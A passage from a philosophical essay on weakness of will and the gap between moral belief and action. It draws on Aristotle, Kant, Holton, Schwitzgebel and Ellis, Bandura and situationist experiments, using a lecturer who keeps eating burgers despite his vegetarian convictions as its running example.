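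One cigarette does little harm, and a smoker can always stop after the next one, so it is unclear how a resolution to quit could ever work. Ainslie argues that it works because people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do in future. Holton replies that, for this to help, a smoker would have to believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette and that she never will if she smokes it. The second belief is hard to justify, because many people give up only after several failed attempts. Holton also thinks that Ainslie's explanation misdescribes the experience, because keeping a resolution usually feels like an effort, not like discovering that one desire is stronger than another. He concludes that willpower is a separate ability that helps determine what people do, whatever the strength of their desires.

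A person can also show weakness and end up doing what they think right. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, take an example from Frank Jackson. Rosemary is pregnant and judges, on religious and moral grounds, that she should not have an abortion. She decides to have one anyway and goes to the clinic, but leaves at the last moment because she is afraid of the pain. Cohen and Handfield say that she is weak twice, first when she decides against her judgment and again when she fails to keep to her decision. Because of the second weakness, her conduct matches her moral belief, though only by luck. If she had overcome her fear and had the abortion, she would have been strong-willed in acting against her best judgment, a possibility that Yao, in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, thinks philosophers have neglected.

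Rosemary's case also counts against a reply to Holton. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) uses Aristotle to argue that acting against one's judgment is the basic failure, and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it. This is plausible for Max, who would have no reason to make resolutions about meat if he could trust himself to do what he thought best. But Rosemary's decision went against her judgment, so it was not an attempt to act on that judgment, and she was still weak in abandoning the decision.

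Holton originally claimed that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean breaking a resolution, and that only philosophers use it to mean acting against one's better judgment. Mele tested this with surveys and argued that people use it for both. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran their own experiments and concluded that Holton and Mele were both partly wrong. People were most willing to speak of weakness in cases that combined several features, and less willing as those features were removed. These included acting against one's judgment and breaking a resolution, but neither was enough alone. Whether the act was morally good or bad also mattered.

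So we can't settle which account is correct by looking at ordinary usage. We also have reason to be cautious about calling Max weak. If people apply the phrase "weakness of will" based partly on what they think of an act, a vegetarian and a butcher might disagree about whether Max is weak even if they agree about everything that went on in his mind.

### Schapiro's view

Davidson, Mele and Holton all think the weak-willed person makes a choice, though a bad one. In a 2021 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, Tamar Schapiro argues instead that such a person abandons their "post as deliberator", the job of deciding what to do.

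Schapiro's view comes from Kant. She thinks that each of us has an instinctive part, which she calls the inner animal, that responds to things before we have decided anything. When Max smells the grill, he already feels drawn to the burger, but it is still his job to decide whether to make eating it his aim, on a principle he can take responsibility for. If he is weak, he stops deciding and lets the inclination carry him along, as if he were only an animal, rather than choosing a worse principle. Schapiro calls this bad faith, because a person can never be only an animal and so remains responsible.

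This fits Sam fairly well. He has finished working out what is best, but his conclusion makes no difference to what he does, as though pouring another glass were no longer his decision. It fits less well when giving in takes some thought. Austin's diner calmly helps himself to a second portion of ice cream, and Max has to join a queue, choose his toppings and find his card. These look like the actions of someone who has decided to have a burger. Schapiro could reply that animals also go to some trouble to get food, and that working out how to get something does not show that a person has decided to get it. But the entry suggests that, on her view, weak-willed action may not be action at all, and it is hard to accept that Max does not act when he orders his burger.

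### Gaps without temptation

These accounts work best for someone who has decided on a particular act and then faces temptation. Suppose a woman resolves to tell a friend that his business plan will ruin him, but when he is sitting in front of her, looking hopeful, she says that it sounds promising. Her wish to avoid the conversation has grown because his disappointment would come at once, while the ruin is a year away. She has broken her resolution whether she still thinks that she should tell him, as Mele allows, or has persuaded herself that it can wait.

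Many moral failures are less dramatic. A man believes that he ought to give money to famine relief, has the money, and does not get round to it. He would hardly notice the loss, so no rival pleasure tempts him. Michael Stocker, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses, thinks that how much people's values motivate them depends on things like mood, energy and interest. That may explain why the man does nothing on a particular evening. If he judges that evening that it would be best to give the money immediately, he is akratic. But he may only ever think that he should give at some point, in which case there is no moment at which he acts against his judgment.

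A settled habit is harder still. Suppose Max has ordered the same burger every working day for ten years. Haas's own theory might seem to help, because she argues that people have several systems for making choices, including one that compares options and one that repeats what has worked before. In a familiar setting, the habitual system may control what a person does even when the other system rates a different option more highly. Haas explains the man who gets up to brush his teeth this way. Her theory could also explain Max's lunches in the weeks after the arguments first convinced him, if he stood in the queue thinking he should have the stew and then automatically ordered the burger.

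After ten years, he probably doesn't think about it. If he forms no view about today's lunch, he has no better judgment to act against. He has never resolved to stop, so he breaks no resolution, and he feels no struggle in which his willpower could fail. He still believes that eating meat is wrong and says so in class every year. To explain why he has never tried to stop, we would have to look at what he has come to care about over those ten years, not only at what happens at the counter.

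## Virtue ethics: the gap as a flaw of character

Aristotle cared less about why someone does wrong on one occasion than about what sort of person keeps doing it. Virtue ethicists follow him in starting from character. They think the gap between belief and conduct usually shows that a person has the right opinions about what to do but has not yet learned to want to do it.

Aristotle describes the possibilities in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which has the title *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice* in the Standard Ebooks edition. Assume for the sake of the example that Max is right about meat, and imagine four people who face his choice of lunch:

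| Character | Judgment | Desire | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | The stew is right | Wants the stew | Eats the stew |
| Continence | The stew is right | Wants the burger | Eats the stew |
| Incontinence | The stew is right | Wants the burger | Eats the burger |
| Vice | The burger is fine | Wants the burger | Eats the burger |

Incontinence is the traditional English word for akrasia, and only the incontinent person acts against his own judgment. A vicious person's judgment, desire and action agree, as a virtuous person's do, but he judges badly because he thinks the pleasure in front of him is always worth having. So Max could close his gap by giving up his objection to eating meat, without becoming any better. Aristotle places most people somewhere between continence and incontinence, leaning a little towards incontinence.

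The scale assumes that the judgment is true. In Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to tell a lie. Neoptolemus abandons his resolution because he loves the truth and lying pains him, and Aristotle does not count him as incontinent. Aristotle would presumably say the same of Huckleberry Finn.

For Aristotle, incontinence in the strict sense concerns only bodily pleasures. He extends the word to people who go too far over money, honour or anger, but he judges anger less harshly. He compares it to a servant who runs off before hearing the whole order and then carries it out wrongly. An angry person has noticed an insult and drawn a conclusion from it, whereas someone driven by appetite only has to notice that something is pleasant.

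Aristotle also calls people soft when they give way to discomforts that most people can bear. His example is a man who lets his cloak drag along the ground because lifting it is too much trouble. The man who believes in famine relief but never gets round to giving may be soft in this sense, since filling in the form is only a bother.

### Knowing as a drunk man knows

Aristotle rejects Socrates' denial of incontinence, but he ends up conceding some of it. His explanation relies on the difference between having knowledge and using it. A sleeping doctor, for example, still knows medicine but isn't using it.

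In the practical syllogism, as scholars call Aristotle's model of practical reasoning, a general premise combines with one about the thing in front of you. If someone thinks that all sweet things are to be tasted, and sees that this thing is sweet, he tastes it at once unless something prevents him. Max has the materials for two arguments as he stands at the counter:

- Meat is not to be eaten, and this is meat.
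- Burgers are delicious, and this is a burger.

If Max put the premises about meat together, he would walk on to the stew. But he is hungry, and Aristotle thinks appetite can set the body in motion. Max notices that this is a burger but stops considering that it is also the meat he was lecturing about. He still knows this, but only in the way that someone who is asleep, mad or drunk knows things.

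Max might even repeat his lecture while he queues, but for Aristotle this would not prove that he knows what he is saying. Drunk men recite the verses of Empedocles, and students recite sentences before they understand them. The meaning has to become part of a person, which takes time. Until then, someone who says the right thing under the influence of passion speaks much as an actor does. Aristotle therefore agrees with Socrates that passion does not overpower knowledge in the full sense. It disturbs only a person's grasp of the particular case.

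Aristotle has more evidence for this view than Hare has for the similar-looking claim that Diane's lunch proves she didn't mean what she said. Aristotle points out that the incontinent man does not think the act good until the passion comes, and he expects the man to recover afterwards as a drunk man sobers up. A researcher could therefore check whether Max sees the matter clearly at eleven and at three, and less clearly at half past twelve, as Aristotle's account predicts.

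The account works less well for people who see clearly throughout. Aristotle distinguishes hasty people, who follow passion without stopping to think, from weak people, who think, reach the right conclusion and don't stick to it. He says forewarning can save a person from haste. Max is hasty if the smell of the grill takes him by surprise. Bratman's Sam is weak, because he has drunk most of a bottle of wine, agrees that he should stop and carries on. It is hard to say what Sam has failed to notice, and the comparison with drunkenness does not seem to explain why he keeps drinking.

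### Why vice is worse and continence is not enough

An incontinent person might seem to be in a worse state than a vicious one. An argument might correct the vicious person's mistaken opinion, but an incontinent person like Max already accepts the argument. Aristotle quotes a proverb for this: "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" (Standard Ebooks translation).

Aristotle rejects the suggestion because he doubts that argument can reach the vicious man. Reasoning about what to do starts from a view of what is worth pursuing, and people get that view from their nature or training rather than from proofs, just as mathematicians don't prove their starting points. Someone who has come to believe in pursuing every pleasure feels no remorse, and a critic has nothing to appeal to. The incontinent man still has the right goal and regrets missing it. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic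 disease such as consumption, and incontinence to epilepsy, which comes in fits. He also likens the incontinent man to a city that has good laws but never applies them, and the vicious man to a city that applies bad ones.

This ranking is based on the state of the person, not the harm he does. It makes no difference to the animal whether the diner feels bad afterwards, and Aristotle admits that the incontinent man and the vicious man act alike. By the tenth year, Max fits none of the four characters, because he still has the incontinent man's opinions but, like the vicious man, feels no remorse.

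The continent person does the right thing although it is hard, but she still has bad desires. Many people would give her the most credit, and Aristotle agrees that continence is good, though he says it would be nothing to admire if the desires it overcame were weak. Suppose two colleagues both order the meatless stew. One enjoys it and talks to her friends, while the other spends lunch looking at somebody else's burger. They act equally well today, but the second relies on an effort that she may not manage when she is tired, and she still thinks of the animal mainly as something she is missing.

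### Reasons that fall silent

John McDowell distinguishes virtue from continence more sharply. He thinks that once a virtuous person sees what the situation requires, the taste of the burger is no longer a reason for her at all, so she doesn't weigh it against the animal's suffering. McDowell says that the requirement "silences" it. He compares virtue to perception, since the virtuous person acts differently because she sees the situation differently. Long-standing vegetarians sometimes describe something similar when they say that meat has stopped looking like food.

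*Virtuous Construal* (Vigani, 2019) contrasts McDowell's view with the view that virtue only overrides other reasons. In one example, a woman would like another piece of chocolate cake, but taking it would leave her dinner guests short. On the overriding view, she can admit that the cake's deliciousness is a reason to eat it, though fairness easily outweighs it. On McDowell's view, the cake's deliciousness gives her no reason to eat it in this situation.

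A harder case than cake is a woman who turns down a job she has wanted for years because her father is dying and needs her. If the job now gives her no reason to go, it is hard to see what she loses by staying or why she should grieve over it, yet her grief seems appropriate. Baxley's *The price of virtue* argues that acting virtuously can involve a loss and that a wise person recognises it. Liberti's *Virtue and Continence* describes the same worry and reports Vigani's defence of McDowell, that a virtuous person's moral outlook leads her to see the situation only as an occasion for virtue. That may explain how silencing happens, but a daughter who saw her father's illness only in that way would still have overlooked what she was giving up.

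A compromise would be to say that the virtuous person recognises the loss but feels no temptation. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction Between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this compromise is unstable, because if the daughter may rightly grieve for the job, there is no principled reason why she may not also feel drawn to it. Aristotle's continent man has bad desires, and wanting a good job is not bad, so Aristotle could perhaps allow her to struggle without ranking her below the virtuous. He could not allow Max the same if Max's desire for the burger is bad.

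### Habit and practical wisdom

Aristotle thinks people begin to acquire virtue through habit rather than argument. On his account, as *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, 2019) describes it, children copy people who behave well, and with repetition they come to feel as well as act appropriately. Aristotle calls the result natural virtue and considers it incomplete, since a generous child may still give away her sister's toys. To be fully virtuous, she must know what she is doing and choose it for its own sake, which requires practical wisdom, or phronesis. Practical wisdom differs from cleverness, which helps people find the means to any end, including a bad one.

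Max went through these stages in the wrong order. He formed his opinion of meat as an adult, from arguments, long after he had learned to enjoy it.

Philosophers disagree about how copying adults could turn into critical judgment. Burnyeat proposed two stages, in which habit prepares a child for later reasoning. Sherman thinks that habituation involves reasoning all along. Darnell and colleagues find this plausible because children notice that the people they imitate give reasons and sometimes seem torn. *Phronesis as Unitary Ethical Expertise* (2026) draws on evidence of early empathy and helpfulness to argue that schools should foster practical wisdom from the start, instead of training separate virtues first. Darnell and colleagues admit that their account of how practical wisdom develops is the weakest part of their theory.

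Many people never grow out of incontinence, even if regret makes it curable. Aristotle thinks habitual incontinence is easier to cure than the kind people are born with, but only because nature is even harder to change than habit, which he calls a sort of second nature. He also thinks hasty people are easier to cure than weak people, who make resolutions and break them. This makes sense, because hasty people can learn to stop and think, while weak people already do that and still give in.

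The comparison with epilepsy suggests a further explanation. If the conflict is intermittent, the regret is too, and people can put up with an occasional bad feeling for a lifetime. In the early years, Max may have been miserable for ten minutes after each burger, but the misery had gone by noon the next day, when it would have been useful.

### Measuring practical wisdom

Darnell and colleagues wanted a version of practical wisdom that psychologists could test. They observe that moral reasoning, moral emotions and moral identity (how much being moral matters to a person's sense of self) each predict behaviour only moderately. Practical wisdom, as they define it, brings these together in four components:

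- The constitutive function is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and which virtue it calls for.
- The integrative function is the ability to weigh virtues that conflict, as when someone wonders whether to tell a dying friend about a partner's lifelong infidelity.
- The blueprint is a general idea of a good life, which gives a person a motive to live up to it.
- Emotional regulation brings feelings into line with judgment, by reasoning and not by suppression.

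An older model, from psychologists who developed Kohlberg's work, also has four components, and three of them are much the same. The fourth is the strength of mind and practical skill to carry out a decision. Darnell and colleagues replace it with emotional regulation, because a practically wise person already wants to do what is right and needn't force herself. Their model describes how to reach what Aristotle called virtue, while the older one leads to continence, in which a person does right by overcoming contrary desires.

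Kristjánsson, Darnell and colleagues (2020), in *Phronesis*, tested the model on 285 adults and 207 adolescents. They combined existing questionnaires with two dilemmas, one about friends who cheat in a test and one about whether to dismiss a friend who is the weakest worker. After some adjustments, the four components fitted together statistically as parts of a single trait, and people who scored higher on this trait also described themselves as more helpful. But participants only rated statements about themselves, such as that they find it easy to help people in a bad situation, and Kristjánsson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of moral conduct.

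McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025), in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, built a new test in which some questions have correct answers. For example, participants should recognise that how they respond to a colleague who takes credit for their work affects their character, and that choosing which book to read next does not. They gave 189 trial questions to 1,998 people in the UK, then checked the results on nearly a thousand more people there and nearly a thousand in the United States. They found ten components, not four. Scores predicted most aspects of how well people said their lives were going two months later, but not their financial security. Scores were most strongly linked to people's ratings of their own character strengths, accounting for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

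The bigger difficulty is that these outcomes also came from questionnaires, and it isn't surprising that people who describe themselves as morally serious rate their characters highly. Max would do well on much of this test, since he can spot a moral issue and his job involves deliberating. But the ability to spot moral issues had no significant correlation with flourishing, and McLoughlin and colleagues comment that knowing the good does not necessarily mean doing it. To find out whether practical wisdom closes the gap, researchers would have to measure people's wisdom, ask them what they ought to do, and then watch what they do.

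Some critics, including Lapsley and the philosopher Christian Miller, suspect the concept is redundant because separate abilities could serve each of its functions. McLoughlin and colleagues compare this to reducing the decathlon to ten unconnected events. The comparison is fair if coordinating the abilities is itself a skill, which the test does not yet establish.

### Whether wisdom ends in a choice or an act

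Sanderse (2026), in *Does Practical Wisdom Solve the Moral Knowledge-Action Gap?*, objects that Darnell's model departs from Aristotle by making action a part of practical wisdom. On Sanderse's reading, practical wisdom ends in a reasoned choice, or *prohairesis*, which need not lead to action. Whether people carry out wise decisions also depends on their social and political surroundings. A nurse may see what a frightened patient needs and decide to sit with him, but be unable to because she has eleven other patients to look after.

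In Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that knowledge makes someone practically wise only if he can also act on it, so nobody can be both wise and incontinent. This seems to conflict with Sanderse's reading, but we can reconcile the two if being able to act means that nothing in the person's own character prevents him from acting. The nurse is then wise even though she never sits down, while Max is not wise because he could easily have had the stew.

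Sanderse's reading, on which practical wisdom ends in a choice, also makes the theory easier to test, because we can ask how often wise choices lead to action. They may do so less often than we would hope. If people counted as wise only when they acted on their judgment, practical wisdom would close the gap by definition, and we would learn nothing about how. Kaplan's claim that people always act as they judge had the same fault.

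### The hurried theology students

John Doris and other situationists doubt that most people have characters of the kind Aristotle describes. They think that features of the situation, often trivial ones, largely determine whether someone behaves well. Darley and Batson's experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) supports their view.

Darley and Batson studied 40 theology students, who had to walk from one building to another to give a short talk. On the way, each came across a shabbily dressed person slumped by the side of the road. Some students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger whom a priest has passed by, and others had a topic unrelated to helping. The researchers also varied how hurried the students were. According to Stanford SPARQ, a social psychology centre, 63% of those not in a hurry stopped. Academy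 4SC's *The Good Samaritan Experiment* gives figures of 45% for those in a moderate hurry and 10% for those in a great hurry.

Darley and Batson found that the topic of the talk made no significant difference. Measures of the students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop either, although they did predict what kind of help a student gave after stopping. Someone with a settled disposition to help should still help when running a few minutes late.

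With 40 students in three conditions, each percentage describes only about a dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the parable. Other situationist findings have a mixed record. Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported in 1972 that people who had just found a coin in a phone booth were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers, but other researchers repeated the experiment two years later and found no effect. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have held up better. His volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and Jerry Burger found nearly as much obedience when he partially repeated the experiment in 2009.

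The helping rates also don't show what the hurried students believed they ought to do. According to Academy 4SC, Darley and Batson thought the students might have felt torn, since arriving on time would help the experimenters. Stanford SPARQ adds that people with time to spare notice more of their surroundings. A student who sees a slumped figure but doesn't register a person in need has made no judgment about this case, so he hasn't acted against one. Aristotle would say he lacked the particular premise.

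Aristotelians often reply that virtue is rare. Aristotle did not expect most people to have it, and Kristjánsson and colleagues write that "very few, if any" people are fully wise. Their theory is therefore consistent with an experiment in which most hurried people walk past someone who needs help. But if hardly anyone is virtuous, virtue explains hardly anyone's behaviour, and everyone else needs advice that suits imperfect people. Ferkany, whose view Kristjánsson and colleagues discuss, suggests that someone who keeps no ice cream at home, for fear of eating it all at once, may be showing practical wisdom. A strict Aristotelian would call this a poor substitute for wanting less ice cream. But if Doris is right that situations influence behaviour more than character does, choosing situations well is a valuable skill.

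Darnell and colleagues instead treat virtue as a matter of degree. The more compassionate someone is, the more likely they are to respond with compassion, allowing for how difficult the situation is. Darley and Batson saw each student only once, so a student who would stop to help nine times out of ten could have walked past that day, just like one who would stop one time in ten.

Miller thinks that most people have neither virtues nor vices but mixed traits. A mixed trait is stable, but it leads to good behaviour in some circumstances and bad behaviour in others. A woman might reliably help people when she feels guilty or cheerful, and reliably hold back when she might embarrass herself. She would look inconsistent to an observer who asked only whether she was kind, but an old friend could predict what she would do. This view accepts the experimental results and keeps the idea of character,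 but it implies that the traits people have don't match those on Aristotle's list.

### Two and a half thousand burgers

Max may have a mixed trait too, if he is scrupulous with his students and careless about what he eats. A theory of weakness of will can explain why he ordered a burger on a particular day. But it would have to repeat that explanation about 2,500 times over the ten years, and it would not explain why the weakness recurs at lunch and not when he marks essays.

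Virtue ethicists can explain the pattern by what Max has learned to enjoy and to notice. He formed his opinion by reading and has used it only in the classroom, while every lunch since then has strengthened the tastes he acquired by eating. This would explain why he struggled less over the thousandth burger than over the first, although he thought equally badly of both. It also explains why another argument would probably not help him much. He would do better to eat the stew, preferably with people who like it, until he likes it himself.

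Max may have limited time to change. Aristotle says that the vicious man, unlike the incontinent man, does not know he is acting badly. If eating burgers bothers Max a little less each year, he may eventually stop objecting to it, and he will probably think he has become more sensible.

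## The gap as bias and self-deception

Max may start thinking of himself as sensible while queuing for lunch, rather than over years. At ten in the morning he says that eating meat is bad. At half past twelve he still believes this, but he decides that it doesn't apply to this burger, because the cafeteria will throw it away if nobody buys it.

Philosophers and psychologists who stress bias think most gaps are like this. People keep the general belief but misjudge their own case, usually in their own favour. They feel no struggle, because nothing they believe at that moment counts decisively against what they are doing. Someone who had heard the lecture would notice a gap at the counter, but Max would think his lunch was reasonable and feel little of the regret that Aristotle expected.

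### Kant on arguing with duty

Kant thought that ordinary people know what duty requires about as well as philosophers do. But they also want to satisfy their needs and inclinations, and doing so seems reasonable to them. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls the result a "natural dialectic", in which people argue against the strict laws of duty, question whether those laws hold or hold so strictly, and try to make them fit what they want.

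Kant's example is someone in trouble who considers making a promise he does not mean to keep. He can't want everyone to do this, because then nobody would believe promises and his own would be useless. So he still wants other people to follow the rule, but makes an exception for himself, or just for this once.

In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, Kant distinguishes three grades of the human propensity to evil, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* describes as a propensity to put the moral law below self-conceit. Applied to Max, they look like this:

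- **Frailty:** Max adopts the principle of not eating meat, but he is too weak to follow it when he smells the grill.
- **Impurity:** Max follows the principle only when he has some other motive as well, such as impressing a vegetarian colleague.
- **Depravity:** Max puts his appetite first and follows the principle only if it doesn't cost him a lunch he likes.

Only frailty is weakness of will. If Max is impure, he may eat the stew every day that his colleague joins him, and nobody will see a gap until she changes jobs. If he is depraved, he isn't acting against his judgment when he orders the burger, because he already judges by a rule that ranks his appetite above the animal. First Things' *Radical Evil* points out that people with this propensity may still do what the moral law requires, as Max would whenever he happened to want the stew.

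Through the natural dialectic, Max could move from frailty to depravity without noticing. He sees each exception as a more careful reading of his principle, and after enough exceptions the principle forbids only the meat he doesn't want to eat.

### Rationalization

Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller gives her a twenty-dollar bill in change instead of a one. She notices immediately. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet ones last week, and that almost everyone keeps the extra money. She keeps the twenty. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

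*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) uses Dana's case to explain rationalization. A person favours a conclusion because of something that isn't evidence for it, in this case her wish for the money. That wish then biases her search for reasons, and she settles on reasons that don't mention it. She isn't lying, because she accepts the reasons at least for a moment. There is also nothing wrong with looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion. If ice-cream manufacturers published a study showing that ice cream adds three years to your life, you could fairly assume that it had a flaw and go looking for one.

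Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two signs that Dana was rationalizing, though they don't prove it. One is that she would have been just as confident if these particular reasons hadn't occurred to her. The other is that she wouldn't have found them good enough if she hadn't wanted the money. Even a strongly motivated person may give up a conclusion when she can't find a passable argument for it, so Dana might have handed the money back if she had thought of no excuses.

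Max does badly on the second test. If a student had said that morning that the animal was already dead, Max would have had a rebuttal ready.

Rationalization is harder to detect when each person's reasons are respectable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment in which Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked people to assess college applicants. Some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower than white ones. When the applicant was Black, they also tended to say that the measure he had done worse on mattered more. It is defensible to give more weight to test scores or to school records, and a participant could have sincerely held either view. We can see the bias only by comparing participants who saw different applicants.

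This is also why looking inward doesn't help much. People generally think they are less biased than others, and someone who searches his own reasoning for bias and finds none may become more confident in it. Kant hoped that philosophy would protect people from the natural dialectic, but training in philosophy doesn't seem to help either. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' verdicts as much as other people's. Afterwards, the philosophers were also at least as likely as other people to endorse general principles that fitted their verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect Kant himself of rationalizing. He argued that women and servants should not vote, and that the law need not protect babies born outside marriage, since marriage is the law and they were therefore born outside the law.

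Diane is a problem for this account because she offers no excuse for eating her cheeseburger. Perhaps her bias affects only how much she thinks the wrong matters, not whether she thinks it is wrong. But if she says it matters a great deal and still eats the cheeseburger, she doesn't seem to be deceiving herself about anything.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people normally keep to their standards because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. Before doing something they would otherwise condemn, they first have to justify it to themselves. He called this moral disengagement. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* lists the eight ways of doing it that he identified. Imagine a landlord who believes that he owes his tenants a warm home and has left a broken boiler unrepaired since November:

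| Mechanism | What the landlord tells himself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | Putting off repairs lets me keep the rent low. |
| Euphemistic labelling | This is deferred maintenance. |
| Advantageous comparison | The flats next door have rats. |
| Displacement of responsibility | My agent decides when to call the plumber. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Four of us own the building, and the others haven't done anything either. |
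| Distortion of consequences | It has been a mild winter. |
| Dehumanization | Flat 6 is always complaining. |
| Attribution of blame | She broke it by fiddling with the dial. |

Some of these excuses, such as the mild winter, may be true, which makes them more useful to him. Excuses can also be very ordinary. *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement* gives the example of a healthy employee who calls in sick and thinks of it as self-care.

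Some evidence suggests that moral disengagement matters outside the laboratory. *Compliance Disengagement in Research* reports a study that followed young people at risk of antisocial behaviour. Moral disengagement was more closely linked to such behaviour than any feature of the young people's surroundings that the researchers measured, but this link doesn't show that disengagement caused the behaviour.

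Bandura's theory also implies that the excuses reduce guilt, but the findings conflict. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* reviews research on employees who do something wrong for their firm's benefit. Guiltier employees morally disengaged more in some studies and less in others. Both results could fit the theory, because guilt may prompt people to look for an excuse and then fade once they find one. To test this, researchers would have to measure guilt before and after the excuse.

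### Bounded ethicality and ethical fading

Dana and the landlord at least consider whether they are doing wrong, even if they answer dishonestly. Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and their colleagues, who study decisions in organisations, think that people often don't. They use the term bounded ethicality for the limits of attention and self-knowledge that lead people to act against their own values without realising it. Suppose an auditor's firm wants to keep a client. She examines the client's doubtful accounts, honestly concludes that they are sound, and would be offended if anyone suggested that the fee had influenced her.

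Ethical fading, a term from Tenbrunsel and David Messick, is the process by which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision. In one of their experiments, participants played managers in a polluting industry who had agreed to run expensive equipment that cleaned their emissions. Some faced a small fine if an inspector caught them breaking the agreement, and others faced no penalty. Those who faced the fine broke the agreement more often and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. The fine seems to have made them think about the cost of breaking the agreement instead of their obligation to keep it. But they may have seen the moral question and used the fine as an excuse, which would be rationalization rather than fading. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what participants were thinking about before they chose.

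In *The Ethical Mirage* (2010), Tenbrunsel, Bazerman and colleagues argue that people judge the same act by different standards at different times. When they predict what they will do, they think about what they should do. When they act, they think about what they want. When they look back, they think again about what they should have done, but they remember selectively or relax the standard until their conduct meets it. For example, Max might expect on Sunday to eat vegetable stew all week, choose what he wants for lunch on Tuesday, and on Friday remember eating more vegetables than he did.

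The change between Sunday and Tuesday resembles the reversals that Ainslie's curve predicts. The theory adds the false memory on Friday, which explains why Max learns nothing from his failures and makes the same prediction the next Sunday.

The evidence is better for the mistaken predictions than for the rest. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions. Most said they would refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged such interviews with other women, who thought the interviews were real, nobody refused. But the women who imagined the interview expected to be angry, while those who went through it were more often afraid. The interviewed women may have thought throughout that they ought to refuse but been too frightened to do it. If so, the women who imagined the interview were wrong about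 how they would feel, and the results don't show a change of standard.

### Whether rationalizing can be useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization often benefits people. Much of what we do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning, and these influences tend to serve us well because evolution, experience and culture have shaped them. Someone who invents beliefs and desires that would have made her action reasonable, and then adopts them, is wrong about why she acted, but she may still end up with true beliefs.

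Pregnant women in Fiji, for example, follow a taboo against certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who avoids it only because everyone else does might explain her behaviour to herself by supposing that the food is dangerous. She would be right, and she could then work out that she shouldn't give it to a sick relative. But most of the mothers told interviewers that they already thought the food was risky, as Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out in a reply published with Cushman's paper. This weakens the example, because those mothers didn't need to invent a reason.

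Huckleberry Finn is a better example for Cushman's purposes. If Huck had looked at his failure to turn Jim in and concluded that Jim must deserve his freedom, he would have been rationalizing, and his moral beliefs would have improved. When people behave better than their principles, inventing a principle to match the behaviour closes the gap by improving their beliefs.

Max's habit is different. Over ten years of eating burgers, he has learned which lunches are tasty and filling, but the animal's suffering never made a burger less enjoyable, so it didn't influence what he learned. If he infers from his habit that eating meat is fine, he is relying on a process that left out the suffering his lecture was about. Jake Quilty-Dunn, another of the commentators, cites experiments in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had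 eaten cashews, even though eating beef gives no evidence about what cows feel. Quilty-Dunn thinks such changes of belief protect people's good opinion of themselves, which keeps them motivated but doesn't make them better informed.

In response, Cushman accepts that there are two kinds of rationalization. One is self-serving and tends to make reasoning worse, and the other extracts useful information and tends to make it better. He also asks whether rationalizing is bad in itself or only when people use it to defend bad acts, as a chef's knife is bad only when used in a fight. The question is fair, but it doesn't much help someone trying to work out whether what he eats is morally wrong, because both kinds of rationalization feel like finally understanding what he thought all along.

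### Biased by whose standard

To call a judgment biased is to say that something has pulled it away from where it should be. If Max decides at the counter that eating this burger is all right, a critic who calls his judgment biased seems to assume that eating it is wrong. A butcher might say that Max was biased in the classroom, where he enjoys winning arguments and his profession rewards surprising conclusions, and that hunger has brought him back to common sense.

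Schwitzgebel and Ellis can answer part of this objection, because their tests use the person's own standard. Dana would condemn a stranger for doing what she did, and the only difference is who gets the nineteen dollars. We can see that something is wrong with her reasoning without a theory of property. Likewise, Max accepts at lunch an argument he would reject in class, and we can notice this without deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

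But this shows only that his judgments conflict, and he could resolve the conflict by accepting the argument in class too. Dana does something similar later in the example. She sees a man called Julio keep extra change at a café, remembers the newspaper, and concludes that he is doing nothing wrong. She is now consistent, and no wish is distorting her view of Julio, but that view still rests on the excuse she made for herself.

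The tests also depend on knowing which factors are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question. A strict utilitarian would call a mother biased for thinking her own son's school fees matter more than a stranger's medicine, but most other people would call her a good parent. So an accusation of bias is most convincing when the accused would agree that the factor shouldn't count. Dana would presumably agree that wanting money doesn't entitle her to it. Otherwise, accusing someone of bias may be just a way of disagreeing with them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that being quick to see rationalization in opponents can itself be a rationalization for ignoring them.

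### Failing without noticing

If Max doesn't notice that he is misjudging his case, he isn't choosing to do what he thinks is wrong, so it would be unfair to accuse him of that. If he is at fault, it must be for something else, possibly something he did earlier.

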